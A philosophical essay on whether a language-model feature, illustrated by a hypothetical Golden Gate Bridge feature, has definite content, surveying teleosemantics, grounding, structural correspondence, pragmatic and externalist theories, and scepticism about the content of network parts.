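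## Can a feature's use or training history fix its meaning?

Suppose a feature of a language model is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a researcher finds that raising its activation makes the model write about the bridge. The researcher could label the feature "the bridge", "the name 'Golden Gate Bridge'" or "tourism at the bridge". All three labels fit most of the texts that activate it, because people who write about the bridge usually name it and many of them write for visitors.

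The labels differ in what they count as a mistake. The table gives three texts on which the feature is active.

| Text | If it stands for the bridge | If it stands for the name | If it stands for tourism there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A travel guide recommends walking across the Golden Gate Bridge | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An engineer describes rust on the suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay | Correct | Error | Error |
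| A critic reviews a band called Golden Gate Bridge | Error | Correct | Error |

Under a fourth label, "any of these", the feature is correct every time. To choose among the four, the researcher needs a theory of what the feature should be active on.

### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. But the bridge is only one cause in a chain that also includes visitors, their writing and the model's earlier layers, and the theory doesn't explain why the state represents the bridge rather than one of the others.

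The theory also faces the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren take from Fodor. If the band review activates the feature, the band is one of the feature's causes, and its content becomes "the bridge or the band". The feature can then never be wrong.

Testing the feature on more texts would not settle its meaning, because each surprising text only makes the list of alternatives longer. A state also need not represent its most frequent cause. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, it makes sense for a predator detector to give many false alarms, because a single missed predator can be fatal. If wind in the bushes causes nine alarms out of ten, the detector still represents predators, and those nine alarms are errors.

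### What a state is for

According to teleosemantics, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from its history. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of indicating edges because evolution favoured animals whose cells did so. Certain drawings make people see the edges of a triangle that aren't there. If the cells respond to these missing edges, they misrepresent the drawing, however reliably it activates them.

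A function can be more specific than the behaviour it explains. A frog snaps its tongue at small black flying things. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) follows Nicholas Shea in saying that frogs kept this habit because such things were usually flies, or usually nutritious. A frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has therefore failed, even though it behaved as usual.

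On this account, what the bridge feature stands for depends on why training kept it. If it reduced the model's errors by indicating that a text was about the bridge, whatever words the text used, then it stands for the bridge, and its activity on the band review is an error. If it helped only to predict the word "Bridge" after "Golden Gate", it stands for the name, and its activity on the band review is not an error. If it helped mostly to predict text about opening hours and viewpoints, it stands for tourism at the bridge.

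On this account, a feature's meaning depends on which texts it helped predict during training, so finding the texts that activate it today is not enough. Developers often save copies of a model during training. A researcher could disable the feature in each copy and measure how much worse the copy predicts engineering reports, travel guides, and texts that use the name for other things.

The answer may still be indefinite. "Fly" and "nutritious object" explain the frog's habit about equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about perfectly determinate content are misguided, because a theory of content is a scientific theory whose purpose is to explain behaviour. The indefiniteness matters little for frogs, which rarely meet a fly that isn't nutritious. It matters more for the bridge feature, because a user might easily ask the model about the band. If the training texts that named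 the bridge were always about the bridge, the feature's record of reducing errors supports both labels, and its history doesn't settle what the feature means in the band review.

### Networks with the wrong history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would describe the Golden Gate Bridge as well as the original person could. But neither evolution nor learning shaped its brain, so if content comes from history, its thoughts are not about anything.

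Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts this conclusion for a newly created Swampman. Once Swampman acts, gets feedback and settles into habits that work, its states begin to acquire content. In Shea's theory, functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution, so the theory can also cover neural networks.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the same case for a language model. An untrained network's random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. On their view, the untrained network's states represent nothing, because nothing in its history distinguishes its successes from its failures. Brief further training would start to change this. In a variant, a model trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as one also trained to give good answers. It would have whatever content text prediction can supply, but none that depends on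 the additional training.

Here the two networks have the same weights, but their features differ in content, whereas networks related by a parameter symmetry differ at least in their weights. Every probe, swap and similarity matrix would give identical results for both networks, so a teleosemantic claim also needs evidence about the training data and objective. People who download only a model's weights may have no evidence about either.

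Whether this counts against the theory depends on what a claim about content is for. A researcher who wants to predict or steer the two networks can ignore their histories. But history matters for judging whether a feature is mistaken, and the simple causal theory failed because it could not account for mistakes.

### Does training give features functions?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared a computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the neural network version the vector grounding problem. A language model turns vectors into other vectors, so it is unclear how any of them could refer to something in the world, such as a bridge.

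They separate this question from several others that go under the name of "grounding", such as whether a word has links to sensory images or to other words. They also say that a state can have content without amounting to knowledge or understanding. Their blog post about the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* by Coelho Mollo and Millière, states two conditions for a state to refer to something:

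1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

They think the first condition is the easy one, since people who write about the bridge link the model to it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. Williams sees a difficulty, since people often write about things that are absent, fictional or false, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But the bridge feature only has to carry information about what a text is about, which is easier to get from words.

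The second condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate training task is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can add a standard that depends on the world. Developers commonly adjust a model so that people prefer its answers. Suppose judges see two answers about when the bridge opened, one giving 1937 and the other 1957, and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then changes the weights to make answers like the first more probable and answers like the second less probable. If an internal state contributes to this because it carries information about the bridge, then carrying that information is its function. When such a state leads the model to get a fact wrong, the state has failed at that function.

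A more tentative argument concerns models trained only to predict text. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. One example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that correspond to whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed a square in the activations from the opponent's to the current player's, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Tracking the board helped the network predict moves, so on this view its internal states have the function of indicating the state of the board.

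Othello has fixed rules and a small set of pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect text prediction to produce such states only in limited domains. Writing about bridges is much less orderly, so the argument for the bridge feature rests mainly on training for accurate answers.

### Objections to the argument from training

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher of language, objects that later training only slightly changes what a model can do, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have content. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

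This reply is fair, but the argument has a related gap. Training for accuracy may select for a network that answers well without selecting for any particular feature. If text prediction had already produced the bridge feature, and later training left it alone, then perhaps nothing selected it for its information about the bridge. The blog post says that helpful states persist through later training because they carry relevant information. A researcher could test that causal claim by damaging the feature in several copies of the model and then continuing to train them. If the feature returns in copies trained for accurate answers about the bridge, but not in copies trained on unrelated subjects, then accuracy about the bridge helps keep the feature in place.

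Cojocariu (2026) raises a different objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Developers select language models for producing suitable language, and any connection to the world comes from the human raters. A frog that eats dirt goes hungry whatever anyone believes, but a model's false answer goes uncorrected if the raters believe it.

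Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state's dependence on people explains how it got its content and doesn't show that it has none. Beliefs about uranium depend on other people too. This answers the objection that the content is borrowed, but not the problem of raters' mistakes. If raters reward whatever sounds right to them, then by the reasoning about the frog, their approval determined what was selected. If they look up the facts and reward true answers, the facts helped determine what was selected. So whether a feature stands for the bridge or for what raters believe about the bridge may depend on how the raters worked. Developers could record how they worked, but experiments on the network would not reveal it.

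A commenter on the blog post worried that states acquire functions too easily. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, so anyone who accepts the two conditions may have to accept that those states have content too. This is less troubling if having content falls far short of having a mind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière insist.

A feature that is active on photographs of the bridge as well as on its name in several languages probably does not stand for the English name. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training on pictures is enough to establish reference. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and nothing rewarded it for tracking the bridge beyond that. In their blog post, they are more optimistic about recent robot-control models, whose training connects what the system perceives and does with whether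 it succeeds.

### Structure that a system exploits

The geometry of a model's activations often resembles something in the world, as with the linear maps of places that Gurnee and Tegmark found. The resemblance alone establishes little because, as Newman pointed out, any collection with enough members can match a given structure. Williams argues that a structural correspondence can still help to fix content if the system exploits it to succeed at a task. For example, each place cell in a rat's brain is active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

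Exploitation has two parts. The first, which Williams calls causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal relations in question. For example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and some arrangement of their hues might match something in the world. But nothing in the brain responds to these differences in hue, so the hues represent nothing.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a language model answers a question about the capital of Poland, one of its layers adds a vector that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector when the model was processing other countries, and it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It often raised the capital's rank without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. If the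 model uses this vector to get from a country to its capital, then the offset between two points in activation space affects the output, unlike the color of a neuron.

The other part is success relevance, which requires that the system succeed at its task because its internal structure matches the external one. For example, the distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. This match could not explain how the frog catches flies, even if the frog's brain does respond to the distances between its activation patterns.

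### What counts as success for a model that handles only text

Success relevance is difficult to establish for many language models because they take in text and produce text. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and few people have heard. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has made a mistake if its task is to state the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. In the second case, the structure that explains its success could be the pattern of words in text, which resembles real geography only because people usually write accurately about it.

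Williams uses a model's training history to determine its task. Text prediction penalises improbable continuations but not false ones, so a model with no further training has the task of producing probable text. Training on human judgements of honesty and helpfulness selects against false answers because they are false, so the model's task then involves the world.

This is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about Othello, though it sounds stricter. Williams allows that a model whose only task is prediction might represent real geography to help it predict. For example, it could continue a passage in the voice of someone bad at geography by starting from the true capital and adjusting the answer away from it. But it might equally rely on word patterns throughout, so we can't tell from the training history which structure a given layer uses.

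Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits the structure of real-world relations or the structure of word patterns. The two differ in places. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, even though Canberra is the capital. A researcher could adjust a layer's geometry to match the real relations more closely, and in a separate run adjust it to match the word patterns more closely. The model should be exploiting the structure whose adjustment improves its performance more.

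The model's features for landmarks might be arranged partly by distance on a map and partly by how often people mention two landmarks together. The Golden Gate Bridge is close to San Francisco's city hall and far from the Brooklyn Bridge, but writers may mention the two bridges together more often. If moving the Golden Gate Bridge feature towards its place on the map helps more than moving it towards the position that word patterns predict, then the feature's position represents where the bridge is. A misplaced feature is then an error even if no text ever reveals it. If the second move helps more, the position represents something about writing.

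Whether a feature helps depends on what the model was trained to do. In a model that has only learned to predict text, a feature helps if it raises the probability the model gives to what people actually write, while in a model that developers also trained to answer truthfully, it helps if it makes the answers more likely to be true.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 comes close to this design. They moved two language models' activations for city names further from the positions that a probe had predicted from the cities' real coordinates. The models became much worse at naming each city's country, while moving the activations closer to the predicted positions helped only slightly. Williams notes that the team should have scored the answers by probability rather than truth, because the models had learned only to predict text. Williams adds that the team did not try improving the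 match with word patterns, so the result doesn't show that the map matters more than those patterns.

### Content that depends on the question

Harding's criterion of use also requires changing an internal state and measuring whether performance gets worse. But Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, whereas Williams wants the training history to determine it. If the researcher decides that the task is to describe the bridge accurately, damage to the bridge feature shows up as false statements about the bridge, but if the task is to complete names, it shows up as missing words.

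Pragmatic theories of representation accept this dependence on the researcher. They hold that what a state represents depends partly on what someone is trying to explain. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue for such a theory of the brain. They point out that neuroscientists often treat one state of a group of neurons as representing several things at once. Suppose two neurons respond to features X and Y of the world as follows:

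n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

If X is 4 and Y is 2, the neurons' activities are 3 and 1. Neither activity alone determines X or Y, but their sum is X (4) and their difference is Y (2).

In a 2013 study by Mante and colleagues, two monkeys watched moving dots, some red and some green. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of movement or the main colour. The same population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both at once, along nearly perpendicular directions in the space of its activity. Hacohen and Vishne argue that representation is exclusive, meaning that a state represents one thing rather than another. They conclude that facts about the brain are compatible with several contents, and that the choice among them has to depend on the researcher's interests.

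Their conclusion is about neuroscience, and it is weaker when applied to neural networks. Interpretability researchers often treat a direction as the vehicle, so they would say that the sum and the difference are two vehicles with one content each. The argument works better for a single direction that a network uses for more than one purpose. For example, one later part of the model might use the bridge feature to recall engineering facts, while another uses it to choose a tone suited to travel writing. Someone explaining the model's factual answers would say that the feature represents the bridge, so its activation on the engineer's report is correct. Someone explaining the model's style would say that the feature represents tourism, so the same activation is an error, because it makes the model describe rust in the tone of travel writing.

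Pragmatic theories limit which labels a feature can have, because they still require an objective correspondence between the feature and what it represents. They also make it important to find out which later components read a feature and what each does with it. Teleosemantics gives a different reason to trace these uses. Landau and Keren stress that a state's function depends on the parts of the system that use it as well as on what produces it. If two uses of a feature both contributed to training keeping it, a teleosemanticist may have to accept that the feature has two functions and therefore two standards of error.

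### Content that outside facts determine

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think researchers who search a network's computations for its contents are looking in the wrong place. They compare the search to examining a dollar bill's atoms, molecules and threads to discover why it is valuable. A bill's value depends on how people treat it, and Cappelen and Dever argue that content likewise depends on a system's environment and society.

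This position, externalism, is familiar from the philosophy of language. People who live surrounded by water have beliefs about water. People with the same internal organisation who lived surrounded by a different clear liquid would have beliefs about that liquid. We can apply the same reasoning to the bridge feature. Suppose people on a distant planet had written exactly the same texts about a different bridge, and developers there had trained an identical model on them. The two features would have the same activations and effects. But each would stand for the bridge that its own texts were about, so a statement that was false of one bridge could be true of the other.

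Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her credit rather than of anything else. They look for the answer in the network's connections to people, including its training on the judgements of human credit assessors. They also warn that philosophers designed existing externalist theories for humans, who evolved and grow up among other speakers, so researchers have to remove those human details before applying the theories to machines.

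Externalism explains a model's words better than it explains the model's internal features. When the model prints "Golden Gate Bridge", the words already have a use among English speakers, but no community uses the feature to refer to anything. Lucie asks what an activation of 13,483 in a middle neuron means about her, and Cappelen and Dever concede that their account reveals nothing about the reasoning inside the network. To connect a feature with words whose meaning society has settled, someone has to find out which words activate it and which words it promotes. Evidence about the model's computation therefore complements evidence about social use. Cappelen and Dever also say that internal states may help fix content.

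The external evidence consists of facts about where the training text came from, what its writers were discussing and who corrected the model. It could show whether a feature refers to one bridge or another with the same name, which no intervention on activations could do.

### Perhaps there is no definite content

All of these theories assume that a feature is the sort of thing that has content. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that we have no good general reason to think so. Duede accepts that a network as a whole represents its target, because its inputs and outputs correspond to things such as a person's height and weight, but doubts that individual units, layers and weights correspond to individual aspects of that target.

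Scientific models vary in how many of their parts have a meaning. In a simple statistical formula that predicts weight from height, nearly every term has one. Lattice gas models, which physicists have used to study how fluids flow, are at the other extreme. They consist of points that move around a grid by simple rules. They reproduce the large-scale flow of a fluid, but the grid and the timing of the steps don't describe a real fluid. Duede thinks the evidence places deep networks near the lattice gas end. On this view, the model's statement about when the bridge opened can be false, but the feature's activity on the band review is neither right nor wrong, because the feature is one of many parts that jointly produce the output.

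Duede's claim is about what the evidence justifies. Networks are too opaque for anyone to read the roles of their parts directly, but Duede accepts that this doesn't prove the parts lack meanings, so new evidence could change the verdict. Othello-GPT is a good case against denying that any network part has a meaning, because changing the direction for one square had the effect that changing the square itself should have. But it is a small network for a game with exact rules. For larger models, the instability of sparse autoencoder features across training runs supports Duede's caution. The most relevant experiments for this position would measure how much of a network people can interpret this way, rather than whether they can find one good feature.

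A feature could also have a definite content that no English phrase expresses. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly alien, since their training and standards of success differ so much from ours. The bridge feature might track a property that helped to predict text and overlaps heavily with the bridge, but also covers a few other landmarks in a grouping no person would find natural. All three of the researcher's labels would then be wrong, and so would their predictions about when the feature errs. The researcher would do better to ask which inputs the feature responds to in the same way than to score it against a list of English labels.

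A more practical sceptic might stop talking about content and treat the feature's activity as a sign that the text is probably about the bridge, which a monitoring system could rely on. Cappelen and Dever consider this proposal for an imaginary stop-sign detector and doubt that it avoids the problem. Training ensures only that the detector responds to some complicated property that most of the training photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. Image classifiers that perform very well can fail badly when someone adds a few bits of coloured tape to an object or changes pixels in ways that people can't see. To trust the detector on new photographs, we need a reason to expect that property to keep accompanying stop signs.

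Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a good theory of when to trust the detector would come very close to being a theory of content. The bridge feature supports their conjecture. Its record on travel guides doesn't help us decide whether to trust it on a review of the band, because the bridge, the name and tourism at the bridge are all possible meanings that fit that record equally well.
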